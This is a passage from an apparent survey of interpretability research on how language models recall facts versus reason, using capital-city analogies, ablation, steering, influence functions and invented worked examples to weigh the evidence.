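The correlations are for the short-phrase instruction. The last column shows that the models nearly stopped making up answers when the prompt invited them to admit ignorance. So even when a model has an operation that yields an answer, some other process can hold the answer back, and the wording of the prompt strongly affects whether that happens.

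Lu and colleagues also examined wrong answers about real subjects. Of 13,960 such answers, 81% were plausible, meaning they were the right type of thing, such as the wrong country for a landmark. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation leads the model to the region where the vectors for countries or constellations lie, even if the model then selects the wrong one.

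The definition of plausibility may account for part of this result. One model named a "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. This answer counted as implausible because no publicly known person has that name, although it is the sort of name his father might have had. The definition gives an advantage to relations with a short list of famous answers, because a wrong country is nearly always a real country, whereas an invented father is rarely a public figure.

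The number of possible answers also complicates the main result. A relation with only a few likely answers is probably easier both to fit with a linear map and to guess. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in six ways, and the link between linearity and made-up answers remained statistically significant in five. The exception was the effective number of answers, which counts common answers more heavily than rare ones. With that control, adding linearity raised the share of variation explained only from 61% to 65%. Linearity may well matter, but these data can't cleanly separate its effect from that of the number of possible answers.

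The evidence is all correlational, as Lu and colleagues say. They didn't apply the fitted maps to the invented subjects or alter a relation's linearity to see whether the answers changed. They also couldn't measure how often the relations appear in the models' training text, and the OLMo results suggest that frequency is closely tied to linearity. A model might answer questions about landmarks more readily just because it has seen many such questions answered. The test also doesn't include capitals, so it would be useful to add a question about the capital of an invented country.

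Even so, the results suggest testing the Warsaw analogy with an invented country. If a model completes "Poland is to Warsaw as X is to" with a city when X is invented, it can't have recalled X's capital. It may have applied part of a relation, or only produced the right type of answer. So answering "Beijing" for China shows stored knowledge only if the model also rejects other cities that would be plausible without that knowledge.

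### How written reasoning helps recall

Most of the experiments so far tested models that answer immediately. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which helps even with questions that need no reasoning in the ordinary sense.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three models whose written reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked two sets of factual questions, 2,000 in all, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Most of the questions require only one fact. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not appear to help more with multi-step questions, although there were few of these. The models had evidently stored facts that they could hardly ever produce without writing first.

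On this measure, a model with 100 attempts can be right by luck, and reasoning could raise its score merely by making its guesses more varied. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in half of the questions by choosing relations with many possible answers. Reasoning also improved scores when the models had only one attempt.

They found two causes. To isolate the first, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra processing that longer text allows. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition worsened results on the first set.

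The other cause is the content of the reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. Across the questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the improvement that reasoning had produced over many attempts, and they helped clearly more than meaningless text of similar length.

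Recall and reasoning can therefore both contribute to an answer. The name Birendra comes from the weights, but the model finds it more easily after retrieving related facts. In the Warsaw analogy, a model that writes before answering might state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The relation would then appear in the text as the word "capital", and the rest of the task would resemble an ordinary question about China's capital. Experiments on the vector at "Warsaw" would miss part of this process unless they also covered the words the model wrote.

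Facts that the model makes up while working toward an answer can make that answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each stated fact with a model that could search the web. On the set with more varied questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the stated facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap exists because errors are more likely at every stage on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

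## Looking for separate recall and reasoning in weights, activations and training text

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact, as with the tenth king of Nepal, but recall and reasoning might still rely on different parts of the model. Several teams have looked for such a division by comparing whole tasks, such as trivia questions and logic puzzles, instead of single prompts. If the division exists, it might help determine how a model produces the answer "Beijing".

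These comparisons can mislead because trivia questions and logic puzzles also differ in length, wording, difficulty and type of answer. Damage that impairs only one ability is also hard to interpret. If a model can no longer recall facts after researchers remove part of it, but still solves true-or-false puzzles, recall may simply be easier to disrupt. Recalling a fact can mean finding one name among thousands, while guessing would solve half of the puzzles. The case for separate parts is much stronger if removing a different part impairs reasoning but leaves recall intact. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in brain injuries and call it a double dissociation.

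### Why a factual analogy belongs in both categories

The Warsaw analogy involves both reasoning and recall. Working out the capital-of relation from Poland and Warsaw resembles a puzzle in which the solver infers a rule from an example, while getting from China to Beijing is a trivia question. A model that answers by association skips the inference but still has to recall "Beijing". Evidence that the model used its recall components would therefore fit both explanations, association and applying the relation. Changing the relation from capital to currency leaves the same problem, because the model also has to recall "yuan".

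It would be more useful to know whether answering the analogy also depends on the model's reasoning components. One test is to damage those components and compare the effect on the analogy with the effect on the direct prompt "The capital of China is", which names the relation. If the model infers the relation from the first pair, the damage should hurt the analogy more. The studies of whole tasks didn't include factual analogies, so their results are only indirect evidence.

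### Removing the weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to look for a division between recall and reasoning in a model's weights. (Jack Merullo also led the study that transplanted capital-city vectors.) The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction.

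For a single memorised passage, curvature is high in some directions because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction matters a little to each of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1, and another matters to only one memorised text, with a curvature of 50. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction still has a curvature of 1, while the second has 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Directions that matter to only a few texts therefore have low average curvature, so one can find them without knowing which texts the model has memorised.

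To apply this to a feed-forward layer, Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^T$$

Each piece responds to a direction $v_j$ in the incoming vector and writes to a direction $u_i$ in the output, with strength $C_{ij}$. To estimate its curvature, the researchers multiplied two averages over about 20 million tokens of text, one of how strongly incoming vectors point along $v_j$ and one of how sensitive the loss is to changes along $u_i$. In layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, they kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

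The formula has the same form as the matrix $M$, which stores one product per country. If the model used each country's product only for prompts about that country, the products would have low average curvature and the edit would remove many of them. The edit would keep a component that the model uses for all capitals.

After the edit, the model could recite only 3% to 16% of the passages it had memorised. It kept 74% to 86% of its original accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory, 93% to 99% when the prompt included a source text, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. Arithmetic accuracy fell further than factual recall, to 66% to 74% of the original, so the edit didn't simply separate recall from reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest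 that the model either memorises sums or calculates them with precise, narrowly used weights, but their data don't show which.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the damage could be general. As a check, the edit can be compared with a second method, which trains a mask to suppress known memorised passages and harmed ordinary prediction slightly more.

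| Task | Original model | After removing flat pieces | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA, with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| True-or-false logical expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

General damage can't explain why the first edit hurt facts and arithmetic so much more than the mask did. The two TriviaQA rows give the best comparison between tasks, because their questions come from the same benchmark and differ mainly in whether a source is available. The result is also consistent with what happened when feed-forward layers were removed from BLOOM, which hurt the model's prediction of words it had to recall from memory more than words it could copy.

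The logic results are less convincing. Guessing would solve half of the true-or-false items, and the original model scored only 15% on a task about tracking seven shuffled objects, which is about chance, so it had no ability to lose. Merullo and colleagues also didn't try removing the pieces with the highest curvature to see whether reasoning could be harmed without recall. Doing so would probably harm both, since many kinds of text depend on those pieces.

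For factual analogies, the differences between relations matter most. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on countries and their largest cities barely changed. The edited model still answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The model may use a shared operation for common relations, but the edit could also have kept "Paris" simply because it is common. A link that comes up often in the 20 million tokens gets a higher average curvature, even if it serves only one country. In that case, "Beijing" would probably survive too.

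### Disabling layers and attention heads

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tested for damage in both directions. Its reasoning tasks were puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. One lists sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with their translations. "Ofi'at kowi'ã lhiyohli" means "The dog chases the cat", and "Kowi'at ofi'ã lhiyohli" means "The cat chases the dog". The solver has to notice that the ending -at marks who acts and -ã marks who is acted on, then translate new sentences. This is closer than most logic benchmarks to inferring the capital-of relation from the first pair in an analogy.

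The rest of the questions came in pairs based on the same fact. In one pair, the recall question asked for the capital of France. The reasoning question stated that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. There were 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions in total. The researchers recorded which layers, heads and feed-forward units behaved differently on the two sets, then disabled the ones that seemed specialised.

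| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Randomly chosen components | −2% | −2% |

This looks like a double dissociation, but the test is very small. With 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15% corresponds to four or five questions, and a drop of 2% to less than one. The figures are presumably averages over several runs, and a few questions could change them noticeably.

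The paired questions also differ in more than reasoning. Fartale and colleagues describe the two sets as equal in length and difficulty, but the example about France has six words in its recall version and 17 in its reasoning version. The reasoning version also contains its answer, "Europe", which the model can copy, while the recall version doesn't contain "Paris". Components that seem to specialise in reasoning may therefore specialise in long prompts or in copying. About 74% of the attention heads differed significantly between the two sets, and a general difference such as length explains this more easily than a dedicated system for reasoning does.

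The paper is also inconsistent about where the components are. According to its summary, early layers support recall and late layers support reasoning. But the layers that passed cross-validation as specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 of 28, and those for recall ranged from 3 to 25. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments described use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists the other two families as future work.

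The design would still suit factual analogies well. One could disable the supposed reasoning components and see whether the model still completes "The capital of China is" but fails on the Warsaw analogy. Disabling the recall components should impair performance on both prompts. If the model still completed the analogy without the supposed reasoning components, it might have used an association shortcut, or it might infer relations with other components.

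### A direction between reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the residual stream instead of the weights. They averaged the vectors at the last token of many reasoning questions, did the same for memory questions, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

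How far a question's vector lies along $r$ shows whether the question is more like the average reasoning question or the average memory question. The reasoning set included maths word problems, and the memory set included questions about facts. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5.

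The direction separated the two sets in four model families, across subjects and languages. GPT-4o's scores for the MMLU-Pro questions correlated with the questions' positions along the direction at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. This is better evidence than the separation between maths problems and trivia, because all the MMLU-Pro questions have the same format. Programming tasks, which Hong and colleagues regard as needing both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

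They also added multiples of $r$ to the vectors while the models were answering. Shifting the vectors towards reasoning improved scores on maths problems, while shifting them towards memory lowered those scores and improved scores on the MMLU-Pro memory questions. The direction therefore influences the answers, but a single direction doesn't give researchers two components that they can remove separately. A shift towards memory might also make a question's vector resemble that of a typical short trivia question in several respects.

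The gains were also uneven. With the strength of the push tuned on separate questions, Gemma 2 9B improved from 37.5% to 50.1% on the MMLU-Pro memory questions. The four models gained only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on PopQA, whose open questions about people, places and works are the closest to the China question. If the direction controlled access to stored facts in general, one would expect a larger gain on PopQA.

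In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested what else could separate the two kinds of questions, using Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. When Nabi compared maths problems with PopQA questions, prompt length alone was enough to classify 96.5% of them correctly. Nabi then assembled 400 questions from four data sets and matched the lengths of the two groups, which reduced the accuracy from length alone to 65%. But a classifier based only on which words occurred in each question still got 96% right.

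A single direction in the model's vectors reached 99.75%, the same as a classifier using all 1,024 numbers. The words alone did almost as well, so the direction could mostly reflect the difference in vocabulary between maths and trivia. A direction for reasoning may still exist, but separating the two groups is weak evidence for it, so the argument depends mostly on the steering experiments.

Nabi also tested whether the direction changes with further training, by comparing the original model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. The two groups remained almost perfectly separable, but the direction between them had changed, with an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.453 across layers and a low of 0.17. A direction extracted before further training may therefore not work for steering afterwards.

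The old direction may still be useful, though. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so much of the original direction remained. Nabi reports how well each version's own direction separates the groups, but not how well the old direction separates them in the new model. Training also changed more than this direction. The vectors for identical questions changed a great deal, with a cosine similarity of 0.49 between the two versions at the last layer.

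Researchers could test the direction with fewer confounds by taking analogies from one relation and comparing those a model can answer from C alone with those for which it needs the first pair. All would have the same format and type of answer, and nearly the same length. If the second group lay further towards reasoning, the direction might reflect how the model solves an analogy. An intermediate position for analogies as a whole would be weak evidence of how the model solves them, because it could come from needing both abilities or just from wording that resembles neither trivia nor maths. PRISM's classifier has an advantage here because it was built to separate kinds of answers to similar factual prompts.

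### Tracing answers back to training text

If a model learns a general procedure, the same training documents should help it with many different questions. If it learns separate facts, each question should depend on its own documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a document had been absent from training. Up to scaling, the influence of document $z$ on the answer to question $q$ is

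$$I(z,q) = g_q^T H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ and $g_q$ measure how the loss on the document and the loss on the answer change with each weight, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the training data. The influence is positive if learning from the document moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. Dividing by the curvature emphasizes flat directions, where the rest of the training data does little to undo the change. $H$ can't be computed exactly for a model with billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it with a method closely related to the one Merullo and colleagues used.

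They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. A typical factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world and its height.

The documents' influence scores were correlated across reasoning questions that need the same procedure, so a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they contained the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. The top 100 documents for slope problems often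 included a formula or code for calculating a slope.

Reasoning answers contain written steps in a regular format, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this format causes some of the correlation. They therefore added control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation. They also found answers to individual arithmetic steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, so the models could have retrieved those answers from the training text. But the documents are a small sample of that text, and the most influential ones could be missing.

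For analogies, the most important difference is how the questions were grouped. The slope questions all use one procedure with different numbers, while the factual questions ask about unrelated things, such as a mountain's height or the year a library opened. Low correlation among such unrelated questions doesn't show that facts in general have no shared procedure. A fairer comparison would use 20 questions about the capitals of different countries. If documents about other capitals helped the model answer "Beijing", that would suggest it had learned something general about capitals and not only a list.

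A newer study, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what such a search might find. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that should teach them particular facts. They measured accuracy on 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, and counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in all three of the fact's test wordings. For each fact learned by the model trained on the full text, they removed every sentence that names both the subject and the object, and sentences naming only one of them if that name was not too common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

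Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The drop was small because the model lost 261 facts but gained others. Some of the gains occurred because a city missing from the training text was no longer a likely answer. With "Warsaw" removed, for example, the model could correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. A correct answer can therefore come from the absence of a strong alternative, which would be easy to mistake for a general capital-of operation.

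For facts that did depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence. Of these, 19% named both the subject and the object, and 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Between 4% and 9% stated the relation for a different answer, for example by combining "Germany" with "capital of".

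We would expect this last group if the model learned part of capital-of from other countries, but the group is small. The large number of sentences with only one name fits better with the model learning which answers are common. The result also makes the rankings by Ruis and colleagues harder to interpret, because a high influence score doesn't guarantee that a document teaches the fact. However, Sindlinger and colleagues used far smaller models and trained each one only once. More generally, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple word matching beats influence methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

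Researchers could also study the question by controlling the order of training. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text if they first train on abstract, structured data without facts about the world. The aim is to make knowledge and reasoning less entangled. Such a model could learn to infer a relation from example pairs before it has read anything about China. Researchers could then compare it with a normally trained model that knows the same capitals and currencies, and test whether replacing "Warsaw" with "zloty" shifts its answer from "Beijing" to "yuan" more strongly than it shifts the other model's answer.

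## Working through three analogies from prompt to verdict

To find out how a model arrived at one particular answer, a researcher can run the cheap tests first and turn to the model's internal vectors only if the answer is still in doubt. For "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to", a sensible order would be:

1. Ask for the fact directly, with "The capital of China is".
2. Remove the first pair and see whether "China is to" already gives "Beijing".
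3. Replace "Warsaw" with "zloty" and compare the probabilities of "Beijing" and "yuan".
4. Ask the direct question in ten different wordings and count how often the answer stays the same.
5. Apply the logit lens at the last position and note which words lead, and in what order.
6. Block the last position from attending to B.
7. Transplant a vector for a different relation, taken from other prompts, and see whether the answer changes to match.

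The first four tests require only the model's output. The logit lens requires access to the internal vectors. The last two also require changing the computation, and the researcher has to choose which layers to change and how strongly, which leaves more room for error.

The output tests alone often suggest a verdict:

| Verdict | Direct question | Without the first pair | After the relation swap | Across wordings |
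|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Right | Same answer | Same answer, odds hardly change | Stable |
| Relation applied to a stored fact | Right | Different answer | New answer fits the new relation | Stable |
| Plausible guess | Wrong, or no right answer exists | Different answer | New answer is of the right type | Varies |
| Undecided | Right | Same answer | Answer or odds change a lot | Stable |

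All results in the three cases that follow are invented for illustration.

### A famous capital

Suppose two models both complete the Warsaw analogy with "Beijing", and both know China's currency.

| Test (invented results) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Beijing, 97% | Beijing, 98% |
| "China is to" alone | Beijing, 35% (top answer) | Beijing, 30% (top answer) |
| "zloty" replaces "Warsaw" | Beijing 90% → 88%, yuan 1% → 1.1% | Beijing 95% → 10%, yuan 0.5% → 80% |
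| Ten wordings | Beijing in all ten | Beijing in all ten |
| Logit lens | "China", then "Beijing" | "China", then "Beijing" |
| Last position blocked from "Warsaw" | Beijing 90% → 89% | Beijing 95% → 80% |
| Transplanted currency vector | yuan, 70% | yuan, 85% |

Model X used the shortcut, since changing the first pair lowered the odds of "Beijing" against "yuan" by a factor of only 1.1. The transplant did make it answer "yuan", so Model X can use a relation when a vector supplies one, but the first pair in the prompt didn't have that effect. Someone who ran only the transplant would get this case wrong. The logit lens doesn't distinguish the two models, because it shows the same order in both.

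Model Y clearly uses the first pair, since the swap changes the odds by a factor of 1,520. But it also answers "Beijing" without the first pair, and still gives "Beijing" a probability of 80% when the last position can't attend to "Warsaw". After the Warsaw pair, the association and the relation both favour "Beijing", and each is probably strong enough to produce it alone, so the verdict is undecided. Repeating the tests wouldn't change that. Model Y is probably the more realistic of the two, judging by the best models' results on the Dutch analogies.

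### An author, and two tests that disagree

For "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", a good swap replaces Jane Austen with Anne Elliot, the heroine of *Persuasion*. The right answer then changes from George Orwell to Winston Smith, the main character of *1984*. Both answers are people's names, so this is a strict swap, like the one from Ankara to Istanbul.

| Test (invented results) | Result |
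|---|---|
| Direct question | George Orwell, 95% |
| "1984 is to" alone | "the" (George Orwell, 0.4%) |
| "Anne Elliot" replaces "Jane Austen" | Orwell 80% → 5%, Winston Smith 1% → 80% |
| Ten wordings | George Orwell in nine |
| Logit lens | "author", then "George" |
| Last position blocked from "Jane Austen" | Orwell 80% → 77% |
| Transplanted main-character vector | Winston Smith, 65% |

Most of these results suggest that the model applied author-of to a stored fact. However, the swap indicates that B matters a great deal, even though the block indicates that the answer depends little on the last position attending to B.

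There are at least two ways to reconcile them. Information about Jane Austen may have reached the last position indirectly, through the vectors at "as" or "1984". Or "George Orwell" may be the model's default answer in any analogy about *1984*, which "Anne Elliot" overrides. The swap would have the same result in both cases, because it shows that a different B can change the answer but not that the model needed "Jane Austen". The failure of "1984 is to" doesn't rule out a default, because that prompt doesn't look like an analogy.

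The next step is to block every later position from attending to "Jane Austen" at every layer, so that nothing about her can influence the answer. If Orwell's probability falls to 9%, the answer depended on her name and the information reached it indirectly, so the verdict is that the model applied a relation to a stored fact. If the probability stays near 77%, Orwell is the default and the case is as undecided as Model Y's.

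### A country that doesn't exist

The third prompt is "Poland is to Warsaw as Velmora is to". Velmora is an invented country, and a researcher would first have to check that no novel or game uses the name.

| Test (invented results) | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct question | "Velmora City", 20% |
| "Velmora is to" alone | No place name in the top ten |
| "zloty" replaces "Warsaw" | Any city 85% → 4%, any currency 2% → 80% |
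| Ten wordings | Six different cities |
| Logit lens | Many city names rise together, and none leads until the last layer |
| Last position blocked from "Warsaw" | Any city 85% → 30% |
| Transplanted currency vector | A currency, most often "crown" |

On the tests that involve the first pair, this model does at least as well as the one that named Orwell. It responds to the swap, the block and the transplant. But there is no fact for it to recall, and its answer changes with the wording of the question. Its answer is a plausible guess, of the kind that earlier experiments on invented subjects linked to linear relations.

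If the model had answered "Velmora City" in all ten wordings, that stable answer would still have been a guess built from the country's name. Adding "City" to the country's name gives the right answer for Guatemala and Kuwait, so a stable, correct answer about those two countries is weaker evidence of recall than a stable "Beijing".

### Interventions that create unnatural states

A transplant can produce internal vectors that never occur when the model reads ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose all natural vectors are pairs of numbers within distance 1 of the centre. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both natural vectors, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at about 1.41 from the centre.

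Such shifts appeared with three common methods of intervention. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and that pathway may happen to give the expected answer. How much this matters depends on the claim. If a currency vector makes Model X answer "yuan", that shows the vector can have this effect, but not that Model X normally gets to "yuan" that way.

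To study how often this misleads researchers, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

Checking how far an edited vector lies from natural ones didn't help. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway. A better check held each later feed-forward unit within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead remained. This worked well when individual units had left their usual range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

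Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen ran such a search on models with the easier-to-detect pathways, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. Picking the best layer and strength for a transplant is a far weaker search, but it has some of the same risk.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% in one test on "is" and "are", but the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The problem therefore looks real but mostly avoidable, at least in the form Liu and Chen can detect. A relation swap avoids it completely because it only changes words in the prompt, which is a good reason to give it more weight than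 a transplant when the two disagree.

### Components that make up for a removed one

Ablation carries the opposite risk, since other components may compensate for the removed one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and measured how the contributions of later layers changed on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost.

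Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the final normalization, which rescales whatever remains. The size of the effect varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better after losing a head that had supported the right answer, so one can't simply add a standard correction to an ablation result.

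*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads contribute heavily to the answer "Mary". Removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

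The method for finding backups measures what each remaining head contributes before and after the main heads are removed, and identifies those whose importance has grown. It ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

The same check would be useful in the analogies whenever an ablation seems to have no effect. If removing the heads that read "Jane Austen" doesn't change the answer "George Orwell", the researcher should look for heads that have become more important before concluding that the model didn't use her name, though there may be none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search found no compact backup in any of four models after the components that distinguish living from non-living things were removed.

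### Treating a difference in degree as a difference in kind

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair involves no backup component that switches on when another fails. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the right answer, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever the earlier one adds, for a net gain of 2. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the answer loses 2 points instead of 4. The later component is following the same rule as before, but the smaller loss makes it look as though the model has repaired half the damage.

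A single deletion can't distinguish these two explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps in four models judging whether factual statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad's team could test in the GPT-2 small circuit also behaved this way, although Gong and colleagues describe the backups there as dormant. The evidence for proportional responses covers only naturally occurring signal strengths, so it doesn't rule out a switch under stronger damage.

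The verdicts in the worked cases carry the same risk, because each divides a continuous quantity into categories. One way to measure that quantity is to take the natural logarithm of the odds of "Beijing" against "yuan" under each first pair. The average of the two log odds shows how strongly the model favours "Beijing" whatever the first pair, and half their difference shows how much the first pair contributes. This assumes that "Warsaw" and "zloty" shift the log odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The last row uses the earlier hypothetical model that combined the relation with a strong association.

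| Invented model | After "Warsaw" | After "zloty" | Whatever the pair | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Model Y | 5.2 | −2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Relation and strong association | 6.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The model in the last row answers "Beijing" both times, as Model X does, but the first pair affects it almost as much as it affects Model Y. A fixed cut-off between verdicts would be arbitrary because a model could fall anywhere between these rows.

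### What text alone can show

Most leading commercial models return only text, but the first four tests still work on them, though less precisely. If the provider doesn't report probabilities, a researcher can run the same prompt 200 times and count the answers. That would easily reveal Model Y's switch to "yuan", but it would miss small changes. A rise from 1% to 1.1%, for example, adds an average of only a fifth of an answer per 200 runs. A chat model may also respond to "China is to" by asking what the user means, which leaves the strength of the association unclear.

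A model's output can be good evidence of recall when a correct guess is very unlikely. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether leading models reproduce published values of molecular properties digit for digit. It found signs of this in 89 of 264 combinations, and in 47 when the models did as little reasoning as possible. It is not known why reasoning helps, and the output alone may not be enough to find out.

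Researchers can also use text to check whether a model has memorised the test itself. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models received the beginnings of well-known riddles, and the models that reproduced more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them (correlation 0.88). That suggests retrieval, although stronger models might be better at both memorising and solving. For analogies, researchers could give a model the first half of a published test item and see whether it supplies the rest.

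From text alone, a researcher can establish that the first pair changes the answer and that the answer is stable across wordings, but not whether the last position reads "Warsaw" directly, at which layer "Beijing" appears, or whether the model gets from Kenya to Nairobi by the same internal step. Even written reasoning that names the relation doesn't show how the model found the answer.

### Asking the model how it did it

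If asked why it answered "Beijing", a model will probably explain that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so the answer must be the capital of China. Model X could give this explanation as fluently as Model Y, even though Model X ignored the first pair. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after the answer, and that this computation is not guaranteed to use whatever led to the answer.

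Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment on almost exactly this subject. In the original experiment, a model read statements that contradicted a memorised fact, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The experimenters used the model's internal vectors to measure how strongly it favoured each answer, and sorted the results into three levels. They then gave the model worked examples and asked it to predict these levels. Its success seemed to show that it could inspect its own beliefs.

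Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without any of the model's later processing. Llama 3 70B had correctly predicted the strength level of its own memorised fact 46% of the time, and the classifier was correct 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The models may have relied on something as simple as how well known the names are. A model's report about memory and context can therefore be correct and still be an inference from the prompt.

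A report counts as evidence only if it depends on the internal process it describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes this one of its criteria, and also requires that the model couldn't have worked out the report from text it had already produced. Model Y can be used to test both. With the last position blocked from "Warsaw", it usually still answers "Beijing", so the visible text is the same as in a normal run. A researcher could then lift the block and ask how the model got its answer. If the model gives the same explanation about capitals whether or not the block was in place when it answered, it is probably reconstructing that explanation from the text.
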